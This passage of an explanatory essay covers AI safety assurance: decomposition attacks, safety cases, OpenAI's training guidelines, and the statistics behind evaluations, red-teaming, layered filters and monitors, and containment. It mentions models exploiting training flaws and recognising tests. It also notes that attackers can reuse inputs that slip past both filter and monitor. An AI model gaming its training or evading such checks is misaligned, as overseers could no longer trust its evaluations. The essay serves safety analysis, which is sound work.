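A better checker would not settle every case, because harm depends on more than the text. The same paragraph about a toxin can help a doctor or a poisoner, and an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones and ask them in separate conversations. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients to cut costs. Someone might have to carry out the plan to find out how much harm it does.

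Narrower properties are easier to define. A developer can specify precisely that a model must never output a particular password, or that the code it writes must pass a fixed set of tests. Certifying many such properties would be useful, even though it would not prove that the model is safe.

### Safety cases and the probabilities behind them

Developers now offer a different kind of assurance, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, which can combine proofs, tests and expert judgment.

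OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

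The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists some of the measures:

- Penalize models that exploit flaws in their training tasks.
- Track whether models recognize that someone is testing them, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Store records of the agents' activity so that nobody can alter them.
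- Monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically when a serious alert comes in.

These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. In November OpenAI described a wider process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

The evidence in such a process concerns several different probabilities. An evaluation on a set of test prompts estimates the average failure probability for prompts like those. If the model can recognize tests, that average may not hold in real use. Sampling many responses to one prompt estimates the failure probability for that prompt. A monitor's success rate is also an average, taken over the kinds of misbehavior its designers thought to include.

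Red-teaming, in which people or models search for failures, is harder to express as a probability. A failed search shows only that this team did not find a bad prompt with this much effort. Concluding that bad prompts are hard to find resembles making a hardness assumption.

OpenAI also uses several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. How much this adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same inputs. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1 percent of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but 1 percent do when they miss the same attacks. An attacker who finds one of these shared misses can use it again.

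Aviation's safety targets are also averages. A common standard allows a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours, under the conditions that aircraft are likely to meet. Engineers can use such a rate because the weather doesn't depend on where an aircraft is weakest, whereas people who attack chatbots deliberately look for prompts that will make the system fail.

Containment can come closer to a guarantee for every prompt. If a training cluster has no route to the internet, no prompt can give the model one. OpenAI's evidence that no route exists comes partly from having its own models look for one, and a later model may search better.
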